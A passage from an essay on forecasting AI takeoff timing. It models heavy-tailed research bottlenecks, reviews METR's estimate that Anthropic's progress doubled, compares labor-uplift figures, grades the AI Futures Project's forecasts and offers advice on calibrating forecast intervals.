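Still, this kind of randomness adds little to the uncertainty forecasters already include. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model's published takeoff lengths have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the lowest median is paired with the lowest 90th percentile and the highest with the highest, lognormal distributions fitted to the two pairs have σ values of about 1.2 and 1.8. The 90% range for doubling-sized improvements,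 10 to 32 months, implies a σ of only about 0.36. Combining that with a σ of 1.2 raises the total only to 1.25.

Uncertainty about the parameters can also produce a heavy tail by itself. In the smooth version, the time to the limit is inversely proportional to how far the feedback exceeds the level needed for acceleration, so takeoff could be almost endless if that excess could be almost zero. Suppose the excess is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 0.8, a range centered close to Chan, Winter and colleagues' estimate of 0.39. Then takeoff has about a 14% chance of lasting more than five years, and still over a 1% chance of lasting more than 50. Li and colleagues show that a tail like this has an infinite mean. Their exponential waits have a much thinner tail, and with doubling-sized improvements and known parameters, the chance that takeoff lasts more than five years is about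 0.01%.

### Adding a step that nobody can schedule

To represent the remaining work properly, a modeler would add at least one step with a heavy-tailed duration and decide how far AI can shorten it. Suppose takeoff can't begin until a lab solves one problem with a median time of 3 months and a σ of 1.2. In Li and colleagues' model with doubling-sized improvements, this adds about 6 months to the average time and raises the chance of needing more than five years from 0.01% to about 1.6%. That is a large increase for a model with known parameters, but 1.6% is still small compared with the 14% that came from not knowing how strong the feedback is.

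Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project makes a rough adjustment of this kind by hand. To allow for steps that the August version might lack, Halstead gives each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum for takeoff. This removes some of the very fast takeoffs but can't create very long ones, because the minimum doesn't change any takeoff that would already have lasted six months or more.

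A modeler also has to decide what the rest of the lab does while the step is stuck. If everything stops for six months, the rest of the capability curve shifts six months later. Feedback doesn't magnify the delay, because the lab resumes from the same capability at the same speed. An error in r is much worse because it changes every later doubling.

A stuck project delays takeoff less if the lab's other work continues. Suppose the project would have supplied 20% of the lab's progress and the other 80% doesn't depend on it. The lab then moves along the same curve at 80% of its usual speed. After six months it has reached the point it would otherwise have reached after 4.8, so takeoff is only 1.2 months late. The lab has mostly changed the order of its work. But when the missing piece is the last task an AI needs to count as a SAR, reordering other work may not bring that milestone any closer.

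Growing compute can make up for part of a delay. Labs keep buying chips during the delay, so AI researchers have more chips to use once the problem is solved. For this reason, Kokotajlo suspects that a takeoff that starts late would be extremely fast. A delay that postpones the start of takeoff by two years could therefore postpone its end by rather less.

The remaining step could also recur in every round of AI improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of each round the generation time, and shows that capability can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, becoming infinite after four years. If no round can take less than six months, the first three doublings happen on the same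 dates, but every later one takes six months, so growth is fast but steady. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, because training a model or designing a chip will always take some minimum time.

Unlike a floor, the remaining work may be unpredictable. Suppose each doubling in Chan, Winter and colleagues' calculation also needs one piece of work that AI can't speed up, which takes one month on average, with a σ of 1.2.

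| Doubling | Work that AI speeds up (months) | Remaining work, on average (months) | Absolute spread (months) | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.71 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.18 |

The takeoff repeats the eleven-task example with each doubling. Over nine doublings, independent delays partly cancel out, giving a total of 26 months with a standard deviation of 5.4 months. The standard deviation would be 16 months if the same weakness in the AI caused all nine delays.

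## How forecasts have fared and how wide they should be

An early test of takeoff models came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Almost none of the AI Futures Project's simulations had AI speeding up progress that much so soon. Yet AI still couldn't do the most important parts of model training by itself, so the remaining work had not held progress back as one might have feared.

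### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Their central estimate was that the rate of progress had doubled, but they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

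The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the acceleration could not be real.

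METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the remaining work, but outsiders can hardly check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report, including details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and Anthropic's own forecasts. Even those who saw this evidence found much of it open to several interpretations. A search for bottlenecks can also miss a problem that nobody has run into yet.

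dprkay (2026) replotted the public AECI scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a less dramatic pattern, with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. A forecaster who treats the jump as part of the trend will in effect predict another jump every year.

Something similar happened when labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI found that a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before best fitted the data on three of its four measures. Within a few months, labs had changed several things, including how they trained models and how much computation models used to answer. Progress can evidently speed up a lot without AI doing the research.

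### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, since their labor is only one input. Cotra estimates that the doubling requires a labor uplift of about 10x, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Such an uplift helps much more than making the team ten times larger, because people in large teams duplicate work and wait for one another.

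The agreement between 10 and 12 looks impressive, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that staff can judge their own uplift. The figure comes from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji reactions, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier accepted an uplift of 7, then worked out what it meant. Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI models. (The 98% makes sense if working seven times as fast is worth having 7², or 49, times as many people.)

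OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, either answer implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which is far below 12. The total effect of AI is probably larger than 1.3, since GPT-5.2 was already useful. OpenAI's researchers may also use AI differently from Anthropic's.

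Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no increase in labor uplift. Any faster growth in experiment compute would lower the uplift that Cotra's calculation requires.

Greenblatt had been skeptical of such reports since the spring, when Anthropic gave a productivity multiplier of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this figure means Anthropic would be just as well off without its AI if its technical employees did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely.

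Estimates of current labor uplift therefore range from 1.3 to 12, although the lowest measures only the gain over an older model. Under the rule Kwa borrowed, research would be 1.2 times as fast at the low end and 3.9 times as fast at the high end. Anyone forecasting takeoff from today's uplift has to allow for this range even before considering what might go wrong later.

### The AI Futures Project's record

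The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often enough that others can see how they change. Its December 2025 model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for an AC. AI would need to complete, with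 80% reliability, tasks that take a person one year rather than three.

By August the AI Futures Project felt "somewhat more confident". Its three ways of predicting the AC, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three, and two extrapolate from closely related measures of AI capability, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation between each pair of errors were 0.5, for example, the three methods would be worth only 1.5 independent ones.

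In November the forecasters took the doubled pace in METR's report, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive simulations, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

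In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among Lifland and colleagues, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) an even chance of arriving before 2029. The whole group later moved their SAR forecasts to 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

They used several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertain parameters. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of labor uplift gives mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations from their old model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. That filter keeps the old model's structure and selects a small group of runs that were unlikely under the model. If the old forecast was wrong because of the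 model's structure, those runs may be a poor guide to what happens next.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the parameter values and changes to the model itself. They call this analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. The December decision to expect less speedup before full coding automation is an obvious possible cause, because METR's estimate is for that period.

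Much of the error was also in estimates of the present. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

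When the AI Futures Project published its August forecast, Anthropic already had evidence of a much faster pace than outsiders assumed. The forecast's starting speed was too low, and that error affected every later step. The forecast would have missed even if no research problem had been solved unexpectedly quickly.

### A surprise on the fast side

The argument about remaining work is usually used to predict delay, and the delay did not appear in METR's data. This is evidence against the view that the unpredictable parts of research would cancel out the gains from faster coding by late 2026. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the remaining work is unpredictable, because a wide forecast, with a high σ, allows for surprisingly fast progress as well as surprisingly slow progress.

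Forecasters had mostly allowed for delay. In August, Lifland forecast a later AC than the model suggested, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the *AI 2027* model and was glad he had. Halstead thought the model's probabilities were too high and lowered them from 70% to 60% for an AC by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% for one by January 2035. If the time until an AC follows a lognormal distribution, Halstead's changes widen the forecast, raising σ from about 1.2 to 1.5, but they also move the median from 1.8 to 2.3 years away.

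Unknown obstacles are a good reason for a longer late tail, but they justify a later median only if the forecaster has also considered unknown reasons for speed. The typical estimate in the software data Bernhardsson and Flyvbjerg used was about right, so those records give little reason to move the median by default. Halstead did allow for surprises on the fast side after the AC, capping takeoff at two, five or ten years in some simulations because AI might also speed up chip production.

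Other forecasters missed in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

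These misses are not independent, because the forecasters read the same evidence and one another's work. Over a longer period, though, the misses have gone in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. By August the estimate was 70–90%. The scenario was too fast, its forecasters corrected their model toward slower progress, and the corrected model was too slow.

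The direction of the error also depends on what one measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates based on METR's time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those from the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times either figure. The measures may define success differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such large gaps.

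METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, while Naam's figures come from messier work inside companies, so progress could be faster than expected on the first and slower on the second. That would roughly fit with AI improving fastest where it can check its own work, and there could still be a long delay when only work it can't check is left. Tadepalli makes the related point that, even after a SAR, AI that automates AI research might still need data from other fields to match experts in them. Anthropic's acceleration is no evidence about how long that would take.

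One lab over one year is weak evidence. Tadepalli notes that Google's latest models have caught up with the leaders even though outsiders thought its internal models were weaker, which suggests that AI uplift may not yet determine which lab leads. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2, AI's contribution would fall from 1.7 to about 1.2, and the forecasters would have much less to explain.

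Still, an outcome with a 4% chance should reduce trust in the forecast that assigned it. In a normal distribution, that outcome is 1.75 standard deviations above the median. Doubling the standard deviation would have raised its chance to 19%, and raising the median could have done the same. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was far too narrow, and that a suitably wide model would have given the outcome a 20% chance. After seeing the outcome, they should raise the 10% to 36%, which still leaves the original model more likely than not to have been wide enough.

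### Forecasting a number that nobody can measure well

A forecast can also be too narrow because today's value is uncertain. In January 2026, Cotra forecast AI's time horizon on software tasks, at 50% reliability, for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that this already seemed much too conservative, because METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the best model in January.

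METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, compared with about 0.58 for Cotra's forecast. METR was therefore less certain about a model that already existed than Cotra had been about models almost a year away. If Cotra's range did not include measurement error, adding METR's uncertainty would have widened it from 15–40 hours to about 12–50.

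The current pace of progress is also uncertain. Suppose a milestone would take four years at the old rate. It would take 3.1 years at 1.3 times that rate, two years at twice the rate, and 1.3 years at three times the rate. METR would find any of these rates unsurprising today, and this range doesn't account for the possibility that the pace will change again.

### From relative spread to calendar dates

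A forecaster who assumes a lognormal distribution can turn σ into dates by multiplying and dividing the median by e^(1.28σ). This gives an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the milestone comes before the interval and a 10% chance that it comes after.

At σ = 0.5 the factor is 1.9, so a median of 4 years gives an interval from 2.1 to 7.6 years. Suppose AI then automates most of the routine work. The median drops to 1 year, but σ rises to 0.9 because the remaining work is harder to predict. The factor is now 3.2, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.2 years.

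| Median (years) | σ | 80% interval (years) | Width (years) | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.1 to 7.6 | 5.5 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 to 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.2 to 5.6 | 5.5 | 2.28 |

Relative spread doubles between the first and third rows, while the interval shrinks by almost half. With a median of one year, σ would have to reach 1.35 for the interval to be as wide in years as it is in the first row. The standard deviation falls less than the interval, from 2.4 years to 1.7, because it also reflects the rare, very long delays outside the interval.

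In the first row, a government that needs two years to set up a regulator will probably be in time, since the milestone has only about an 8% chance of arriving within two years. In the third row that chance is 78%. The range of likely dates spans fewer years there, but the government has far less time to correct a mistake. A company ordering chips three years ahead may care more about a late arrival, and the third row still leaves an 11% chance that the milestone takes more than three years.

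Lifland and colleagues' methods for forecasting when a SAR will arrive show the same effect. Their results span only about 16 months, from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the latest date is about six times as far from the date of publication as the earliest.

### How wide the interval should be

Forecasters' revisions provide a rough check on σ. If a forecast is well calibrated, its uncertainty should shrink gradually as evidence comes in, and the squares of its revisions, measured on a logarithmic scale, should add up to about σ² by the time the milestone arrives. For σ = 0.5, that total is only about 0.25.

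Kokotajlo's change in early 2026 shortened the expected wait for an AC from about 3.6 years to 2.25, a factor of 1.6. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, and its square is 0.22, so one quarterly update accounts for almost all of the 0.25 variance that σ = 0.5 allows. The November change was larger. Kokotajlo's median for a SAR moved from the end of 2028 to no later than the end of 2027, which shortens the wait by a factor of at least 1.9 and adds at least 0.41 to the variance. Together, the two revisions imply a σ of at least 0.8, even without further surprises.

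This check is rough because it mixes two milestones and uses one forecaster's two largest changes in a year of fast progress. Those changes may also have been larger than the evidence justified, because forecasters can overreact to news, as Tadepalli thinks people did to METR's report. Still, the check suggests that σ = 0.5 is too low for a date several years away, and that 0.8 to 1.2 is a more reasonable starting point. Halstead's 1.5 looks wide compared with other forecasts, but not absurd. Higher values suit forecasts that depend on someone solving a new problem, and lower values suit forecasts that depend on many separate improvements, whose delays partly average out.

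### What a forecaster can do

A forecaster can start by estimating routine work separately from the work that remains after automation. Suppose a milestone needs one year of work that a lab can schedule, followed by a new problem whose duration is lognormal, with a median of six months and σ = 1.2. The 80% interval for the total is 1.1 to 3.3 years. A single lognormal distribution with the same median and upper end would start at 0.7 years, before the lab could finish the scheduled work. If AI then cuts the scheduled year to three months, the interval becomes 0.4 to 2.6 years. Its width in years is the same, but its upper end is now about seven times its lower end, up from three times.

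Separate forecasts for the routine work and the new problem also make it easier to learn from a mistake. If the milestone comes early, the forecaster can see whether the routine work went faster or someone solved the new problem sooner than expected. METR's estimate mainly tests the forecast for the routine work, and a forecaster with only one combined date might wrongly revise their expectations for both.

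Doubts about the model should widen the interval in both directions. If the model has σ = 0.5 and independent doubts about it are equivalent to σ = 0.75, the combined σ is √(0.25 + 0.56), or about 0.9. With a median of one year, the 80% interval grows from 0.5–1.9 years to 0.3–3.2 years. A forecaster who believes that obstacles are more likely than unexpected help can also move the median later, but should do this separately and say why. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a later date reflects evidence or caution.

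Keeping records is the only way to find out whether the intervals are the right width. Each record needs the original estimate, its range, the date and the outcome, and the records need to include milestones that never arrived or that the forecaster stopped tracking. For tasks inside a lab, one can calculate σ directly from the blowup factors. For public forecasts, one can count how often the outcome fell inside the range. If someone's 80% intervals are right and the outcomes are independent, there is a 3% chance that five or fewer of ten intervals will contain the outcome. Ten forecasts about one lab in one year provide much weaker evidence, because they will tend to miss together.

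A forecast's score also depends on how its predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median individual prediction was at 84% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the average over individual predictions was a worse guide. Choosing the scoring rule in advance prevents a forecaster from picking whichever rule gives the more flattering result.

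Finally, forecasters should make a new forecast after each wave of automation, with a higher σ for the tasks it affects until new records accumulate. Waiting for a fixed date may be too slow, because at the rate Kokotajlo estimated in August, coding uplift would rise from 2 to about 2.5 by the next quarterly update.
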